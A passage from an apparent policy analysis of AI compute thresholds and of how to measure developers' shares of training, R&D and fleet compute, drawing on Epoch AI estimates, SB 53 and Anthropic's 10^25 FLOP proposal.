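| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute threshold | 0.24 |
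| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts were much keener on thresholds based on capabilities (1.13) or on the probability and severity of harm (1.07) than on those based on compute. They also disagreed more about whether to have compute thresholds at all than about any other statement in the survey. The disagreement was partly between sectors. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to choose systems for scrutiny (mean −0.17), while the others favoured it (mean 0.79). Private companies would bear most of the cost of that scrutiny, which may explain some of the gap, but they may also know more about how loosely compute and danger are connected. Only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector were from the private sector.

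Schuett and colleagues also analysed a public consultation with 45 participants. Twenty-five of them called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted compute thresholds used only alongside other kinds. Three thought compute was enough by itself.

None of the 98 statements proposed that duties or payments should rise in proportion to compute. The closest was about having two or more tiers. Opinion on it was lukewarm, and nearly 14 percent answered "I don't know". The survey dates from September and October 2024, before SB 53 existed and just as OpenAI was releasing its first reasoning models, so opinions may have changed.

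### Anthropic's case for a lower threshold

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, questioned the American threshold. He reportedly said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some of those models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. He also pointed out that Anthropic had proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

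Anthropic (2026) set out that proposal in June, in a framework written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that build models requiring more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that sell nothing, which SB 53's revenue test misses. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, so a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. Civil penalties would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, but not with its compute.

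If McCandlish's statement is accurate, it is a serious challenge to the 10²⁶ threshold. Missing a frontier model is a worse error for a filter than including a harmless one, because nobody has to examine the models it misses. Under SB 53, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer and need a risk framework if it had trained even one model above 10²⁶. But the law requires a transparency report before release only for models above the threshold, so it would not require one for a Claude model below it, however capable that model was.

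The statement is hard to check, because McCandlish reportedly gave no compute totals for individual models and did not explain how he had counted. The counting method could change the result. If a model took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train and another 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, it would be below the 10²⁶ threshold on pre-training alone but above it under SB 53, which counts both. "Most" is also a weak claim by itself, since developers release small models alongside their best ones and nobody expects the small ones to exceed the threshold. The claim that some of the models below the threshold were at the frontier is more important, and compute totals would be most useful for checking it.

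Anthropic also has an interest in which rules its competitors face. But its proposal would plainly cover Anthropic too, and a company trying to avoid regulation would have little reason to announce that the current threshold misses its models. The timing fits a wider campaign for federal legislation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the law require companies to assess risks before each new training run.

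Anthropic's second condition largely resolves the concern that a 10²⁵ threshold would cover too many models, perhaps 165 by the end of 2028. Under it, regulators would deal only with companies that pass the revenue or spending test. As of June 2025, 12 developers had made all the models above 10²⁵, and some of them might not pass. A lower threshold would mostly mean examining more models from the same few companies.

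If McCandlish is right that one of the leading developers trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the forecast's median of 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028 may be too high. But one company's releases are weak evidence for that, particularly without totals.

This is a bigger problem for compute shares than for thresholds, because lowering a threshold can bring overlooked models back under a law but does not correct a share. If Birch's model, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, were as capable as Alder's, trained with 3.0 × 10²⁶, and the two companies took equal care, they would contribute about equally to the risk. But Birch's compute share would be 25 percent and Alder's 62.5 percent. If Anthropic really has reached the frontier with less compute than its rivals, its compute share understates its contribution in the same way, and nobody outside the company can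 say by how much without the totals.

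## Which computation should count towards a developer's share?

A developer's share would depend on which computation counts, even if every developer published its totals. "Training compute" can mean at least four quantities, and each suits a different theory of how a catastrophe would happen.

| Computation counted | Theory of risk behind it |
|---|---|
| The largest single training run | The danger lies in a developer's most capable model |
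| All final training runs in a period | Each model is a separate source of danger, so more models bring more risk |
| All R&D compute | The danger depends on how fast a developer advances AI |
| The whole compute fleet | The danger grows with everything a developer does, including serving customers |

The legal thresholds apply to single training runs. Comparing developers by their largest run makes sense if only the most advanced models could cause a catastrophe, because a developer's smaller models would then add no risk. Adding up all final runs makes more sense if any of several models could cause a catastrophe, for instance because each has its own flaws and users.

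R&D compute also includes experiments, failed runs and models that the company never releases. A developer that runs more experiments may find better training methods sooner, and these can make its rivals' models more capable as well as its own. But R&D compute includes safety research too, so a company that did more safety research could appear to contribute more risk. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to separate capabilities research from safety research. Companies would log all their computing in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and report how much went to capabilities research. In their invented example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute normally and 20 percent under an agreed slowdown. The company could keep the same number of chips throughout.

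Counting the whole fleet suits risks that grow with use, such as misuse by criminals or unintended behaviour by one of millions of running copies. It also penalises commercial success. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, though these figures come from press reports and are somewhat speculative. Counting inference raises Anthropic's total by about two-thirds. For Z.ai, a Chinese developer with much smaller sales, it added only 5 percent in the first half of 2025.

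### How much of R&D compute goes into final runs

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. But Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took each company's R&D compute spending from these documents and estimated how much of it had paid for final training runs. They started mainly from the FLOP that Epoch AI's database lists for each published model, and converted them into dollars:

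$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For most models, Denain and Wu assumed that runs used Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million.

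Outsiders don't know the true utilisation or price, so Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Most draws fell between 15 and 35 percent for pre-training utilisation and between $1.50 and $3.00 for the hourly price. Across those ranges, the cost of the 10²⁴ FLOP run varies from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Because companies pay for a model's development some months before releasing it, Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later.

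| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Part spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The OpenAI row comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents included projections for the last months of that year and listed $1 billion of research compute as an accounting charge, with the actual cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, on top of $3 billion for training. If the cost were spread over four years instead, total R&D compute would be $7 billion and final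 runs would make up about 7 percent of it.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final runs would come to about 12 percent of its R&D compute spending, close to Z.ai's figure. Z.ai's figure may be slightly too high because its reported R&D compute covers only payments to outside suppliers, not the hardware it owns.

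Three companies are a small sample, and none of the figures covers 2026. But all three used most of their R&D compute for something other than final training runs, even though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times either of the others'.

Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so chips do less arithmetic per dollar in research than in a final run. Final runs therefore make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending. If final runs achieved twice the utilisation of other R&D work, their share at OpenAI would rise from 9.6 percent of spending to about 18 percent of R&D FLOP, and at MiniMax from 22.6 percent to about 37 percent. Final runs would make up half of the FLOP only if their utilisation were more than three times that of other R&D work at MiniMax, and more than nine times at OpenAI. Final runs are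 probably a minority of FLOP too, but the exact percentages would differ from those for spending.

Final-run compute and R&D compute can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites projections that the company's R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

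### How two developers can change places

Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three imaginary developers, each trained one model. Suppose that the final run made up 12 percent of Alder's R&D compute, 24 percent of Birch's and 10 percent of Cedar's, which is roughly the range that Denain and Wu found for spending. Dividing the compute used in each final run by its percentage gives the developer's total R&D compute.

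| Developer | Final run (FLOP) | Share of final runs | R&D compute (FLOP) | Share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 62.5% | 25 × 10²⁶ | 69.4% |
| Birch | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 25% | 5 × 10²⁶ | 13.9% |
| Cedar | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 12.5% | 6 × 10²⁶ | 16.7% |

Birch's final run is twice as large as Cedar's, but Cedar does enough additional research to overtake it in total computation. Alder stays first because its lead is too large for differences in research to reverse. The highest percentage in Denain and Wu's study is about 2.4 times the lowest. If other developers fall within the same range, two of them can swap places only if their final runs differ by less than a factor of 2.4.

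Whether MiniMax or Z.ai has the larger share may depend on which computation counts. MiniMax appears to have spent more on final runs, $32 million against $27 million, while Z.ai spent about 50 percent more on R&D compute. In a comparison of just these two companies, MiniMax's share would be 55 percent by final runs and 40 percent by R&D compute. The first figure depends on including MiniMax's Hailuo video models, without which Z.ai would be ahead on both measures. Counting FLOP can't settle whether video generators belong in a measure of catastrophic risk.

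These differences might be systematic. A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, skip some experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. If so, counting only final runs would give followers a larger share than counting all R&D compute. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, because MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai does not.

### Experiments and unreleased models

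Most existing counting rules measure the compute that went into one model, and they leave out much of what a developer does. The European Commission (2025) lets developers exclude exploratory research and failed experiments. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, also excludes discarded versions of a model. Erben and colleagues agree with these exclusions because they see such experiments as advancing the field in general more than any particular model.

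That is a good reason to leave experiments out of a model's total, but it is also a reason to include them in a developer's share. If Alder's experiments make everybody's models more capable, Alder has added to the risk from all those models, including the ones it didn't train.

A finished model that a company keeps to itself differs from a failed experiment because thieves could steal it, or it could cause harm while the company's own staff use it. A sum of final runs should therefore include it, though outsiders usually have to leave it out. Denain and Wu, for example, omitted models that companies sold directly to customers without a public release, but they doubt that this affected their results much.

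### One base model, several releases

Developers often pre-train one large base model and release several versions of it with different post-training. If Alder's base model took 10²⁶ FLOP and each of three versions took another 10²⁵, Alder used 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Adding up the full compute behind each version would give 3.3 × 10²⁶, because that sum counts the base model three times.

Denain and Wu count a base model only once. In a comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI avoided double counting by excluding models that had been fine-tuned separately from an existing one. This is simpler, but it leaves out the extra training compute, which is not always small. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI allowed for additional training of 1 to 30 percent of the base model's compute.

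Counting the base model's compute once gives the correct total, but it doesn't fit well with the theory that each model is a separate source of danger. Three versions with different skills and users might go wrong in three different ways, yet the second and third each add only 10 percent to Alder's total. Someone who thinks risk depends on the number of models should count models rather than FLOP.

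Combining models causes a similar problem. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that a developer joins into a mixture of experts. They recommend assigning the combined model the compute of its largest component, 10²⁵ FLOP, because joining models does not necessarily create new abilities. That may be sensible for a threshold, but the developer used 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and a share based on its total activity should include all of it.

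### Learning from another model

Many developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. In a related method, distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute behind a distilled model: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the training material. Training the student can take far less compute than either of the others. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute.

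The compute used to generate synthetic training data is the easiest to assign to a developer. The European Commission requires developers to count this compute if the data are private, even for samples they discard, so a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model that relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, generating the data took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its estimates of training compute, so shares calculated from its database would understate the shares of developers that rely on synthetic data.

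The teacher's training is harder to assign. If one company trained both the teacher and the student, counting each run once gives the right total. For example, Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from the much larger Behemoth. A sum of Meta's final runs should include Behemoth's, whether or not Meta released it. A measure based on the largest *released* model could miss most of the compute that made the student capable.

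If the teacher model belongs to a rival, every option has a drawback. Suppose Cedar trained its model on text generated by Alder's. If the compute used to train Alder's model counts only towards Alder's total, the shares stay at 62.5 percent for Alder, 25 percent for Birch and 12.5 percent for Cedar, even though Cedar's model may now be nearly as capable as Alder's. If that compute also counts towards Cedar's total, Cedar's total would rise from 0.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its share to 46 percent. Alder's share would fall to 38 percent and Birch's to 15 percent, so Alder would appear less dangerous because Cedar had copied its model.

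A compromise would count part of Alder's run towards Cedar's share, but Erben and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way to convert the improvement a model gets from another model's data into an amount of compute. Counting each run once, for the developer that carried it out, avoids counting operations that never happened, but it understates what a copier can do.

Adding only the compute used to generate the text to the copier's total would barely change that total. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Suppose each exchange was 2,000 tokens and Claude used 200 billion parameters per token, both of which are guesses. By the 2N rule for inference, generating all of that text would then have taken about 10²² FLOP. At $2.2 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, MiniMax's $32 million would have bought more than a thousand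 times as much. The text was valuable because of the training behind Claude, and the compute for that training is counted in Anthropic's total.

### Which years to count

A share must also be calculated over a specific period. A cumulative share counts all the computation each developer has ever used for training, which seems appropriate if old models remain dangerous. Developers that publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) cannot recall them, so a model from 2023 may still be in use. A share for the current year better measures who is advancing AI now.

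When compute grows rapidly, it matters less whether a developer's share is based on the latest year or on all years. If a developer's compute multiplies by g every year, the latest year accounts for 1 − 1/g of all the compute it has ever used. With fourfold growth, that is 75 percent. The year before accounts for 19 percent, and all earlier years together account for 6 percent.

OpenAI's chip fleet has grown about that fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If each figure is taken as that year's compute, 2023 accounts for less than 5 percent of the three-year total. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third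 quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, which is about four days' spending at the 2026 rate.

A developer's cumulative and current shares are identical if all developers' compute grows at the same rate, and they differ only slightly if growth rates differ moderately. Suppose Alder and Birch use equal amounts of compute this year, but Alder's compute has been tripling annually and Birch's quadrupling. Alder's cumulative share of their combined compute is 53 percent, compared with a current share of 50 percent. The gap would be larger if one company had recently stopped growing.

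Measuring over a short period distorts shares of final runs more than shares of R&D compute, because companies do research all year but complete large training runs only occasionally. If Alder finished one run in December 2025 and the next in January 2027, its share of final runs for 2026 would be zero. Averaging compute over two years would reduce this problem, and with fourfold annual growth the more recent year would still account for most of the compute.

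### A share of what total?

The last choice is the denominator. From narrowest to widest, it could be the compute of a list of named frontier developers, the compute of all AI developers, or all the AI compute in the world. Epoch AI's central estimates give OpenAI about 28 percent of the combined fleets of five leading American developers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute then operating worldwide.

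Changing the denominator multiplies every developer's share by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it would matter a great deal if the shares were used to divide a bill. The five named developers would pay all of it if the denominator were their combined compute, but less than half if it were world compute, and someone would then have to decide who owes the rest.

Counting only named developers means assuming that other companies contribute nothing to the risk. This may be nearly true if only the largest models are dangerous, but it is a poor assumption about followers that train on the leaders' outputs. Including all AI developers would avoid this problem but requires estimates for many companies that publish no accounts, although missing a few small ones would barely affect the leaders' shares. MiniMax and Z.ai's combined reported spending on R&D compute was about 7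 percent of OpenAI's estimated total for 2024.

World compute requires no list, since researchers can estimate the total from chip sales. But it includes chips that do work with little obvious connection to catastrophe, such as choosing which posts people see on Instagram. If that work adds no risk, every frontier developer's share of world compute understates its share of the risk. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer that tripled its computing capacity each year would still see its share of world compute fall.

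Some companies' models also run on other companies' chips. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that including this inference might increase OpenAI's fleet of chips by about 25 percent. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the chips. The question of whether to count this computation towards the developer's share also arises when strangers download an open model and run it on rented hardware, but in that case the developer neither controls the chips nor receives revenue.

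The numerator and denominator must also cover the same kind of compute. Chip sales give a world total for fleets, but they don't show how many of those chips are training models, so they can't provide a total for final runs or R&D compute. For final runs, the widest practical denominator is the total for a database of published models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database for each year of publication and breaks it down by country. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. The same method would work for developers, but it would miss any model whose compute nobody has been able to estimate.

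## What shares do outside estimates give, and how uncertain are they?

Outsiders can estimate compute shares by adding up the training compute of each developer's models, or by estimating how many chips each developer has. The two methods can give very different results. Epoch AI's model estimates for early 2025 would give the largest share to xAI, which develops the Grok models, and none to Google. Its chip estimates for the end of that year put Google's laboratory near the top and xAI last of five. Much of this difference is due to missing data.

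### Estimating one model's training compute

If a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI uses that number. Otherwise it prefers to estimate compute from parameters and training tokens rather than from chips, time and utilisation, because utilisation is often a guess. For large training runs, Epoch AI puts utilisation at around 30 to 50 percent, since chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For the same chips and time, assuming 50 percent instead of 30 percent raises the estimate by two-thirds. Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of the run generating attempts, and Denain and Wu assumed 5 to 20 percent.

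The number format used in training also affects the estimates. An Nvidia H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second but only half as many 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts both kinds equally. A developer that switched to 8-bit training could therefore double its apparent compute without using more chips.

Sometimes the best evidence of how much compute a model's training used is what the training cost. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a roughly ninefold range.

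For models with no usable details of this kind, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute needed to reach the score of the model in question, and takes the median of these estimates. Because training methods improve, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

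Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against a true figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true figure, presumably because the model scored unusually well for its compute.

As the DeepSeek error shows, an efficient developer gets a higher compute estimate when outsiders infer it from benchmark scores than when they calculate it from parameter count and training data. Compute shares that include score-based estimates therefore partly measure how well a developer's models perform. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark performance, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

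Each entry in Epoch AI's database has a confidence grade, which corresponds to a 90 percent interval. The last column below is for a hypothetical case with two developers that have one model each. Outsiders know one model's compute exactly, and their best estimate for the other is the same amount.

| Grade | 90% interval | Possible share of the uncertain developer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 25% to 75% |
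| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 9% to 91% |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3% to 97% |

The grade is based on the least certain of three numbers (compute, parameters and training data), so the compute estimate may be more certain than its grade suggests. But a developer's share can be almost completely uncertain if it is calculated from a "speculative" estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run it knows of. The estimate is based on what xAI disclosed about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much the company scaled up. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million, but cautions that xAI's statements are often vague.

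The two figures for Grok 4, 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10²⁶ operations, can be checked against each other. At their 16-bit peak, H100s would perform 8.8 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so reaching 5 × 10²⁶ would take 57 percent utilisation, which is above the usual range. At 30 to 50 percent, the total would be between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶. If xAI trained in 8-bit format, 29 percent would be enough. Epoch AI's June 2025 list of large models put Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, so the Grok 4 figure is only slightly higher than the one for its predecessor. The 5 × 10²⁶ figure could easily be off by a factor of two, even though xAI disclosed more about this run than most developers do about theirs.

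### Missing models

Eight of the 33 models on the June 2025 list have no compute figure, and four of those are OpenAI's and four are Google DeepMind's. The table adds up the models on the list that five American developers released or announced in the first half of 2025.

| Developer | Models with a figure | Total (FLOP) | Share | Models without a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 57% | None |
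| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 29% | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 8% | GPT-4.1, o3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 6% | None |
| Google DeepMind | None | 0 | 0% | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |

Google DeepMind's share is zero because its three models have no specific compute figures and so add nothing to the total, even though Epoch AI thinks each probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding just Gemini 2.5 Pro, at an assumed 10²⁶ FLOP, would raise DeepMind's share to 11 percent and lower xAI's to 51 percent.

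Developers that keep details secret drop out of the totals as their models become more advanced, so these gaps aren't random. Epoch AI does not infer compute from the scores of reasoning models such as o3, because those scores also depend on the computation the models use when answering. It gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model was newer than the others it was estimating, and better training methods would have made its compute look too high.

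Poleg's breakdown by country has the same weakness. On the June 2025 list, every Chinese model has a figure, while all eight missing figures are for models from American companies or from DeepMind, an American company's British-based laboratory. Calculating shares from that list would overstate China's.

As of May 2026, Epoch AI had only limited data on closed models released after early 2025. It estimates that the compute of the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued, someone would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the summer of 2026, but Grok 4 still holds the record. Growth may have slowed, which would fit McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers could equally have done larger runs that outsiders have no way to measure.

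### Counting chips instead

A company can hide how it trained a model more easily than it can hide a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity available to five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI research division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, renamed after SpaceX bought it). The unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100e.

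The table gives Epoch AI's medians and 90 percent intervals in millions of H100e. Each share is a median divided by the sum of all five medians.

| Developer | End of 2024 | Share | End of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 (0.28–0.49) | 26% | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 29% | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 26% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 14% | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 19% |
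| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) | 17% | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) | 14% | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 10% |
| Total | 1.47 | 100% | 6.15 | 100% |

These are the newest fleet estimates, first released by Epoch AI on 3 September 2026. The releases it lists under AI scaling up to 24 November include new spending figures but no new fleet estimates. Epoch AI has published two numbers for SpaceXAI, 615,000 H100e in its announcement and 635,000 in its documentation. The table uses 635,000, but SpaceXAI's share rounds to 10 percent with either number.

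The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis, because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its computing could draw, which was 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the model converts this power into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. The model includes a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's figures cover cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for the chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

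SpaceXAI's compute is also relatively easy to estimate, because most of its chips are in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has disclosed a lot about them. The two data centres held about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates a one-in-three chance that part of another large cluster was already running by then, so the interval extends much further above the median than below it.

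Google DeepMind has the largest estimated share at the end of 2024 and OpenAI has the largest a year later, but both leads are uncertain. For 2024, the estimate based on cloud spending gives OpenAI 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the estimate based on power. The higher figure would put OpenAI ahead of DeepMind in 2024, with 32 percent against 26. Epoch AI prefers the estimate based on power because the one based on spending requires converting a year's total into a rate for a single day.

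SpaceXAI's share fell from 14 to 10 percent even though its fleet roughly tripled, because the five fleets together more than quadrupled. Anthropic's share rose by five percentage points, partly, perhaps, because Epoch AI changed its method, estimating Anthropic's fleet from spending for 2024 and from power for 2025.

### How far the shares could move

Each interval in the table describes one developer's fleet, not its share. A crude way to find limits for a share is to combine opposite ends of the intervals. For OpenAI's lowest share, take the bottom of its own interval and the top of everyone else's:

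$$\frac{1.25}{1.25 + 2.55 + 1.72 + 1.64 + 0.79} \approx 16\%$$

For its highest share, take the top of its own interval and the bottom of the others', which gives 42 percent. The same calculation for each developer at the end of 2025 gives:

| Developer | Share from medians | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 16% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 14% | 44% |
| Anthropic | 19% | 11% | 33% |
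| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16% | 8% | 31% |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 7% | 18% |

These are outer bounds, not confidence intervals. Each fleet has a 5 percent chance of being below its interval and a 5 percent chance of being above it. If the five errors were independent, the chance that all five fleets were outside their intervals in the directions a bound requires would be about one in three million. A rough calculation that treats the errors as independent and proportional to fleet size gives OpenAI a 90 percent interval of about 21 to 36 percent. On the same assumptions, DeepMind's fleet had about a 40 percent chance of being larger than OpenAI's.

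However, the errors are not fully independent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion set of estimates, warns that this can make overlapping intervals misleading. If two companies' estimates both depend on how many chips Nvidia sold, an error in Nvidia's total moves both estimates in the same direction and partly cancels out in each company's share. Other errors move estimates in opposite directions. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so if Google rented out more than Epoch AI assumed, DeepMind had fewer and Anthropic may have had more.

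Some parts of the ranking are more certain than others. Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in 2025, partly because OpenAI raised about 50 percent more money that year. It thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth. It is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind ranked higher.

OpenAI's share is much smaller when measured against the whole world's computing capacity. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. About 16 million would have been running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.74 million would be 11 to 15 percent of the running total. The five developers together would have 38 percent of the larger total and 51 percent of the smaller one. The 51 percent figure is probably too high, because slower installation would also leave Google and Meta with fewer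 running chips than the medians assume.

The world total also has errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice in its ownership data, inflating the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent. A month earlier it had lowered its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips (Amazon's own AI chip) from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed how many it had deployed. Both corrections predate the September fleet estimates, but they give an idea of how far new disclosures can move the figures.

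### Anthropic by power and by spending

The evidence conflicts most about Anthropic. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, or 74 percent of OpenAI's 1.9. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, or 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion.

Epoch AI mainly uses the power figure, with a wide margin for error. It assumes that about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2 chips, which deliver about a quarter less computing per watt than the rest of the fleet. Anthropic's median in H100e is therefore 68 percent of OpenAI's, compared with 74 percent in power. If Anthropic's fleet were instead 42 percent of OpenAI's, it would total about 0.73 million H100e, and Anthropic's share of the five would be 13 percent instead of 19.

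Cheaper chips could explain part of the conflict, since Anthropic uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google, and these cost less than Nvidia's. But for price to explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to pay almost 40 percent less than OpenAI for each unit of compute.

Timing could explain some more of the gap, because the power figure is for the last day of 2025 and the spending figure covers the whole year. Anthropic's spending appears to have risen sharply during that year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half. If the $6.8 billion for the full year is right, it spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, nearly twice as much. But OpenAI was growing too. If its spending rose smoothly, it spent about $9.9 billion in the second half. Anthropic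 would then have spent 45 percent as much as OpenAI, still far below 68 percent.

The memo's origin also raises doubts, because OpenAI wanted investors to see its lead, as taekim describes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI therefore had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, but the memo's figure is the higher of the two.

The known data centres also support the higher figure. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Another in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000. Together they would make up almost all of a fleet of 0.73 million, and Anthropic also rented significant numbers of Nvidia and Google chips. A fleet of more than a million seems more likely, though the gap in spending remains partly unexplained.

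### Google's and Meta's internal divisions

At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100e of AI chips, more than any other company, and Epoch AI thinks about 3.4 million H100e were running. It is hard to work out how much of this served DeepMind, because Google also rents chips to other companies and uses them for advertising, search and translation.

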